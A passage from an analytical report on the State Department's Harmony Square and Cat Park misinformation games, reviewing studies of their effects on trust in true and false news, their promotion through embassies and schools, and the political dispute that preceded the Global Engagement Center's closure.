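Only one study, by a team that included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, has tested Harmony Square with true posts. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) built a short survey into the game's website. Visitors rated the same eight posts, four true and four false, before and after playing. The posts showed no information about their source. The analysis covers 559 US adults who completed both surveys.

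Between 1 October and 24 November 2022, 257 people played the ordinary game. On 25 November the researchers added a feedback exercise to the end, and by mid-February another 302 people had played that version. In the exercise, players judge whether each of five new headlines is misleading (three are), then learn whether they were right and why. One headline suggests a plot by reporting that a microchip company has opened an office in "Big Pharma's hometown". Players who reject a real headline are reminded that "sometimes a headline is just a headline" and warned against too much suspicion.

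| Change in average rating (scale 1 to 7) | Game alone | Game with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| True posts | −0.36 | +0.77 |
| Gap between true and false posts | +0.02 | +0.96 |

Without feedback, players lowered their ratings of true and false posts by almost the same amount, so the gap between the two ratings barely changed (p = .80). This is Anna's pattern, and the critics would have predicted it.

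With feedback, the gap between players' trust in true and false posts grew by almost a full point (d = 0.57), nearly all of it because they trusted the true posts more. Their ratings of false posts fell only half as far as in the ordinary game. The exercise therefore did little to help people reject falsehoods, but it stopped them from rejecting true posts and raised their trust in these well above where it had started. A separate ROC analysis confirmed that players told true posts from false ones better with feedback than without it (d = 0.39).

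The comparison has some weaknesses. Leder and colleagues did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the winter visitors may have differed from the autumn ones. Nobody did the exercise without the game, so the exercise alone might have worked just as well. The exercise also closely resembles the final survey, which came straight after it, so some of the gain may come from practice at that kind of task.

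The same paper has better evidence on feedback, from two randomised experiments with Bad News (191 and 321 participants). A week after playing, people who had received feedback generally rated both true and false items more accurately than people who had only played the game. One version of the feedback, which also explained the manipulation techniques, helped with true items but not clearly with false ones. The preprint meta-analysis, however, found no significant effect of feedback on discrimination, though it is unclear how similar its feedback exercises were to those in the experiments.

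When 882 people played Bad News with feedback and rated the same eight posts as the Harmony Square players, the gap grew by 0.51 points, about half as much as it had with Harmony Square. Leder and colleagues suggest that the games themselves or the details of the exercises may explain the difference.

Leder and colleagues report that the exercise has since been added to Harmony Square, Bad News and Go Viral!, but they do not mention Cat Park. The version of Harmony Square in the original 2020 trial therefore lacked the exercise, which is an important difference from the later version. No comparable test with true posts exists for Cat Park.

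Researchers also disagree about how much harm the ordinary game could do. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that failing to believe the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood, because people who reject sound evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the myth that 5G towers cause COVID-19 mostly leads to vandalised towers. Leder and colleagues consider the warnings exaggerated. They say that someone whose rating of a true headline drops from 6.5 to 6 still plainly trusts it. They also cite British research that found lower vaccine uptake in regions where people were more susceptible to false news, but no such link with belief in real news.

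In the ordinary game, trust fell by as much as belief in false posts did. A small drop in one matters as much as a small drop in the other, although ten minutes in Harmony Square does seem unlikely to turn anyone against vaccines. Leder and colleagues also urge researchers to look beyond ratings to how entertaining a game is and how many people it can reach. But a game that reaches millions is only useful if it teaches them something, and so far the ratings are the main evidence that it does.

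### Whether manipulation is a sign of falsehood

The games may have difficulty improving players' ability to tell true news from false because true news can also be emotional or polarising. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way. A reader who had learned to distrust polarising language might have distrusted accurate reports about the pandemic.

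A technique helps identify falsehood only if it is more common in false posts than in true ones. Guo and colleagues examined 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, and found an emotional appeal in about 65% of them. Suppose that 65% of false posts are emotional and that half the posts in a feed are false. If only 20% of the true posts are emotional, about three out of four emotional posts are false. If 65% of the true posts are emotional too, an emotional post is no more likely to be false than any other. The collection cannot show which case is closer to reality, because fact-checkers chose which claims to examine and rated more than three-quarters of them false or misleading.

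The Cambridge researchers answer, as they did about the Cat Park trial, that the aim is to recognise manipulation, even in true news. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) present their videos as protection against manipulation techniques. Leder and colleagues likewise say the games are meant to build a skill, such as recognising manipulative content. A true story can frighten people out of proportion to the danger, and it is reasonable to want readers to notice when one does.

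That is a sensible aim, but testing it requires comparing players' responses to manipulative and neutral posts, which the original trials did not do. The later Harmony Square survey also poses a problem for this defence. Its true posts served as examples of ordinary news, and if they were free of manipulation, players of the ordinary game had no reason to trust them less. The defence does not support the broader claim that the games help people spot disinformation, which is how the Global Engagement Center described the benefit of Cat Park to teachers.

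Another possibility is to teach the techniques but explain that their use doesn't prove a claim false. Guo and colleagues tried this in an experiment with 749 American adults, using a written briefing instead of a game. They randomly assigned the participants to five groups. One group, with 145 people, learned about 13 categories of persuasion strategies, practised identifying them, and read a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Everyone then rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones that a language model had written.

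The main measure was the gap between the ratings of true and false claims. It was 0.23 points larger in the group with the full briefing than in the group with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39). The gap was 0.42 points larger for claims about unfamiliar topics, while the briefing made almost no difference for familiar ones. People in the two groups that learned about the strategies were more likely to drop out, so those who stayed may have been unusually motivated.

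Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups, at about 5.1 out of 7. People can evidently learn about manipulation without losing trust in accurate information, at least from a briefing like this one. But the reminder may not explain this, since the group that learned the strategies without it trusted the true claims just as much.

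## How the games were used, and the dispute over them

The GEC was promoting the games around the world through US embassies before most of the scientific argument began. Its instructions from late 2022 show what it wanted diplomats and teachers to do with the games, and the GEC's critics took much of their material from those instructions.

### Promotion through embassies and schools

For Cat Park's launch in October 2022, embassies received a publicity kit, the Global Engagement Center's *Digital Campaign Toolkit* (2022). It contained draft tweets, pictures and a list of good dates for posting them, such as National Cat Day and Halloween. The list also advised embassies to promote the game two to three months before any significant national or regional election in their host country.

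On 31 October the State Department sent a follow-up cable to its posts worldwide in the name of Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Piper, who read it, reports that it suggested having the ambassador play Cat Park with a local influencer or journalist, or taking the game to cat cafes. The GEC planned to use a marketing firm to attract more players. Before elections, embassies were to encourage people to get a "disinformation booster-shot" by playing both games, because the "inoculation effects only last so long". According to the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as government censorship, the cable also suggested asking education ministries to adopt the games for lessons in subjects such as history and civics.

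At least two embassies promoted Cat Park on Twitter. Piper presents both as following the cable, but the US mission in Uganda tweeted on 28 October, three days before the cable's date. The mission may have been working from the publicity kit.

The advice about elections fits poorly with later research. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, most of the effect of Bad News faded within days, and a booster game did not clearly restore it. Someone who played Cat Park two months before an election would probably have little protection left by polling day. The GEC was right that the effect fades, but it had no good evidence that a second game would bring it back.

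The publicity kit for embassies also included the claim that prebunking through a game "has proven more effective" than debunking, with a link to a single journal article as support. "Proven" was too strong. The trials of the GEC's own games cannot support the claim, because they compared players with people who played Tetris, not with people who read a correction. *Whither Harmony Square?* (2021), by Max Haiven, A. T. Kingsmith and Aris Komporozos-Athanasiou in the Los Angeles Review of Books, cites a study by MIT researchers in which debunking after people had seen fake news worked better than prebunking. That study concerned corrections to individual headlines, so it does not show how a game would compare.

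Two of the draft tweets were misleading as well. One announced Cat Park with the words "read the study" but linked to the Harmony Square trial. Another said Cat Park would show how deepfakes can deceive, although the game deals with crudely edited still pictures.

The Global Engagement Center wrote a 90-minute lesson plan for teachers, with 25 minutes for the game and the rest for discussion and explanation. It suggested using the term "information literacy" where "media literacy" is politically sensitive, because it sounds "more innocuous". It also said teachers could talk about the benefits to civil society or social harmony where people do not regard democracy and "liberal values" as the ideal.

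This is practical advice for a teacher who could get into trouble for promoting democracy. But the plan's standard wording is that better media literacy can "increase support for democracy and liberal values", so a teacher who follows the advice would leave out one of the sponsor's aims, which is slightly awkward in a lesson about manipulation.

### The GEC's other game projects

Harmony Square and Cat Park were among several projects that used games to reach audiences exposed to Russian propaganda. Two earlier projects appear in a contract document that the State Department (2024) released to America First Legal, a conservative legal group founded by the former Trump aide Stephen Miller. In 2024, Aftermath reported on calls for applications for three later ones.

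| Project | Period | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| *Factory of Lies*, Georgia | 2019–2020 | Adapt an existing game for a programme to train at least 18,000 young people and others |
| *Bad News*, Baltic states | 2020 | Adapt the game into four languages and reach 100,000 players |
| Game on a sandbox platform | 2024 | $1 million for a game that builds "cognitive resilience to authoritarianism" |
| United with Ukraine game jam | 2024 | $800,000 for an event at which developers create games about propaganda |
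| Esports programme, Ukraine | 2024 | $250,000 to train competitive players to confront propaganda |

The Baltic project was the most similar to Harmony Square. Debunk EU, a Lithuanian organisation, was to adapt the jokes and examples to local events and translate the game into Lithuanian, Latvian, Estonian and Russian. It planned to find pupils and their parents by advertising on the websites where schools post grades, and people over 55 through a popular news portal. DROG, one of the makers of Harmony Square, was to help survey people before and after they played.

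The $1 million project would have reached players differently from Harmony Square and Cat Park, which are separate websites that people have to seek out. A sandbox platform, such as Fortnite, lets people build and share games inside a world that already has a large audience. Foust (2024), in *There's No Dodge Button for Disinformation*, argued that the project's success would depend on whether people enjoyed playing the game, a common problem for games made for policy or education.

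A State Department official told Aftermath that the 2024 projects were the GEC's "largest investment to-date in gaming and digital media literacy", and that the first two games would serve as a blueprint. The official also said that many Ukrainian children had to play indoors because of the war, and that Russia was already spreading propaganda through games.

What came of these plans is much less clear. The figures for Georgia and the Baltics are targets. The three calls from 2024 show what the GEC wanted to fund, but Aftermath names no winners. Applications for the sandbox game and the esports programme closed on 22 May 2024, and the GEC closed seven months later, which left little time to choose a developer and finish a game.

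### Reach and evaluation

The GEC's strategy for 2018 to 2022 had five goals, none of which mentions making foreign publics more resilient. The closest is the first, which includes building the capacity of the US government and its partners to "recognize, understand, expose, and counter" foreign propaganda. The GEC stated the games' purpose more directly in its publicity. When it launched Cat Park, it tweeted that the game develops media and information literacy skills to "build resilience to foreign propaganda and disinformation".

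People had played Harmony Square more than 400,000 times by October 2022, according to the passages of that month's cable that the Foundation for Freedom Online describes. In 2024 the official who spoke to Aftermath put the total for both games at "well over a half million". Harmony Square was available in 18 languages and Cat Park in nine, up from four at its launch.

These are respectable numbers for educational games, but they count plays, so one person may be counted several times and some plays may have lasted only a minute. Neither figure is broken down by country, so it is unclear how many plays came from the audiences abroad that the programme was meant to reach.

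Evidence of classroom use is also limited. The official said that schools and other educational settings overseas had used both games. The cable described lesson plans for Harmony Square, work to bring it into education in Ukraine, and its use before national elections in Latvia. Neither account includes the number of schools or pupils, or what the pupils learned.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) found that this was a general weakness of the GEC. The GEC's leaders had no comprehensive plan for evaluating programmes and could not accurately determine whether the centre was achieving its goals with its $74 million budget. Most of their evaluations dealt with counterterrorism, although only 2 of the GEC's 10 strategic objectives did.

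The inspectors also found that the GEC had no system for evaluating the results of the $8.5 million it sent to 34 embassies in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. Some of that money may have funded Cat Park, though it is not certain that the GEC's funding for the game went through the embassy in The Hague.

Despite their criticisms, the inspectors considered the GEC's offices generally effective at supporting other parts of the government. The GEC accepted all 18 of their recommendations, and the State Department OIG later marked the one about putting the strategy into practice as implemented.

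The State Department had also commissioned an evaluation of nine media literacy projects in Europe and Eurasia, including the Georgian and Baltic ones but not Harmony Square. It was meant to find out, among other things, how long people kept their new skills and which approach changed the behaviour of the most people for the money spent. The contract document that lists these questions was written before there were any results.

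Both GEC games had a randomised trial, so they were better tested than many government information campaigns. But the trials used volunteers from a paid research website, and their results may not carry over to a class of teenagers in Ukraine or Latvia. Cat Park had an optional survey before and after the game that could have helped to show whether they do, but the GEC's toolkits report no results from it.

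### The critics' case

America First Legal obtained the October 2022 cable, and the Foundation for Freedom Online published an analysis of it that November. The foundation's director, Mike Benz, a former State Department official, called Cat Park "simply anti-populist" and accused the department of "picking winners and losers in the marketplace of political beliefs".

The foundation bases its argument mainly on the plot, in which an ordinary political complaint about wasteful spending turns out to be part of a disinformation campaign. It notes that the believer in the cat cult is "a zealous working class citizen". It concludes that young players will learn to see complaints about government corruption as fake. It also finds it ironic that a game against conspiracy theories ends by revealing a conspiracy.

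This criticism has some basis, because the game contains no honest opponent of the park who could show players the difference between a protest and a manipulation campaign. But the foundation presents no evidence that players become less critical of their governments, let alone that they do so "subliminally". The trials did not measure attitudes to government or protest, so the effect is possible but untested.

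The foundation's attack on the Cambridge researchers is weaker, because the foundation equates studying whether a method works on conservatives with targeting them. Under the heading "Targeting US conservatives", it lists a paper whose title says that accuracy nudges, which are prompts to think about whether something is true, have little or no effect on that group.

The criticism soon reached Congress. In a letter to Blinken on 1 May 2023, McCaul, Mast and Issa (2023) and five other Republican members of the House accused the GEC of straying from its mission and subsidising censorship. They wrote that one of its games had "programmed audiences to associate citizen critiques of government waste, fraud, and abuse" with disinformation, and that the other was "apparently modeled off the U.S. 2020 presidential election cycle". The letter names Cat Park only in a footnote, which cites Benz, and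 never names Harmony Square. It also repeats the foundation's list of groups that the Cambridge lab had supposedly targeted.

The games were a small part of the complaint. McCaul and colleagues demanded records about eight organisations, none of which had made the games. They and the House Committee on Small Business were more concerned with groups that rate news outlets or study social media. The committee's 2024 staff report accuses the GEC of having "circumvented its strict international mandate" by promoting technology to companies that moderate Americans' speech.

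Haiven, Kingsmith and Komporozos-Athanasiou criticised Harmony Square from the left in the Los Angeles Review of Books. They argued that the game treated belief in misinformation as an individual failing, when people are often drawn to conspiracy theories because they feel powerless in an unfair economy. They also argued that the designers, by removing recognisable politics, had invited players to identify with a vague, "contentless" centrism, which might suit people who already trust mainstream politics but would do little for those most drawn to conspiracy theories.

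They also objected to the game's treatment of emotion as a warning sign, since Barack Obama's "hope" was as emotional a message as Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again". And they pointed out that people in power have long accused activists of spreading disinformation. They have little else in common with Benz, but both worry that such a game teaches people to be suspicious of those who challenge authority.

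Others are uneasy that the US government funded the games. Mattie Brice, a game designer and academic, told Aftermath that there is "a thin line between 'spreading awareness' and propaganda" in many games with a social purpose. A government has an interest in what people distrust, even when the games' advice is sound. Piper asked the State Department whether Cat Park teaches young people to trust official accounts and dismiss challenges to authority, but received no answer.

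### The defence, and how well it holds up

The GEC's first defence was that the games were for people abroad. It described Cat Park as a game for "international players", wrote its lesson plan for teachers in foreign countries, and praised both games for "reaching foreign audiences". Even the Foundation for Freedom Online acknowledges that this was the GEC's stated purpose. But it worries that nothing stops the games from reaching American schools, since a 2013 change to US law allowed material made for foreign audiences to circulate in the United States.

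For Harmony Square, the defence is only partly convincing. One partner, CISA, is a domestic agency, and nearly half of the trial's participants lived in the United States. The visitors Leder and colleagues later surveyed on the game's website were also American, so Americans were certainly playing it.

The University of Cambridge announced Harmony Square on 6 November 2020, three days after the presidential election and too late to influence how anyone voted. McCaul and colleagues do not explain how the game resembles that election. Its plot involves a contest for the post of "bear controller".

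Cat Park fits the description better. CISA was not a partner, an embassy ran the competition to make it, and the trial left out people in the United States. Americans could still open the website, but there is little sign that the GEC was trying to reach them.

The second defence is that the stories are invented and the games teach techniques rather than opinions. Harmony Square's website describes the town as fictional and adds that "All scenarios are made up." In the lesson plan for Cat Park, the GEC says players learn the general tactics of disinformation rather than facts about "specific truths and untruths". The Harmony Square trial gives this defence some support, since players' politics made no detectable difference to how far their ratings fell.

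An invented story can still have a political slant. Cat Park could have taught the same tricks with headlines, memes and doctored photographs just as well through a story about a city government that spreads lies about its critics. Including both that campaign and the existing one would have answered most of Benz's complaint. The plot also has no foreign power in it, which is a little odd because Congress's rules allowed the GEC to fund the game only to counter foreign propaganda. The GEC could reply that foreign and domestic manipulators use the same methods.

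The lesson plan is less neutral than the game. Its model example of disinformation is the Russian government's claim that the United States led or planned the 2014 uprising in Ukraine. The GEC had good reason to dispute that claim, and countering Russian propaganda was its job. But a teacher who uses the example is telling pupils to distrust one government on the advice of its rival. Teachers could easily replace the example, and the GEC encouraged them to adapt the lesson to their own setting.

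### The closure of the GEC

The December 2016 law that expanded the GEC's mission also set it to end eight years later. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had held up its renewal since 2022, at first over staffing, organisation and priorities, and then increasingly over censorship. The GEC closed in December 2024. The committee's Republicans take credit for the closure. In the committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, Bill Huizenga said that Congress had "terminated" the GEC after the committee's investigation exposed it.

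The State Department still had a smaller counter-propaganda office until Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismantled it in 2025, as Lawfare noted. In 2026 Rubio sent a cable instructing embassies to launch their own campaigns against foreign propaganda. Its five goals include countering hostile narratives, supporting pro-American local voices and "telling America's story", according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Like the Cat Park cable, it recommends working with local influencers and academics. But it puts more emphasis on promoting the American side of the story, and none of its five goals is to teach people how manipulation works.

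The games had their own websites, separate from the State Department's, so the closures did not automatically take them offline. In July 2026 Harmony Square still had a page on the Bad News website. The page invites anyone who wants to adapt the game for their own use to get in touch, but it does not list who now runs the game.
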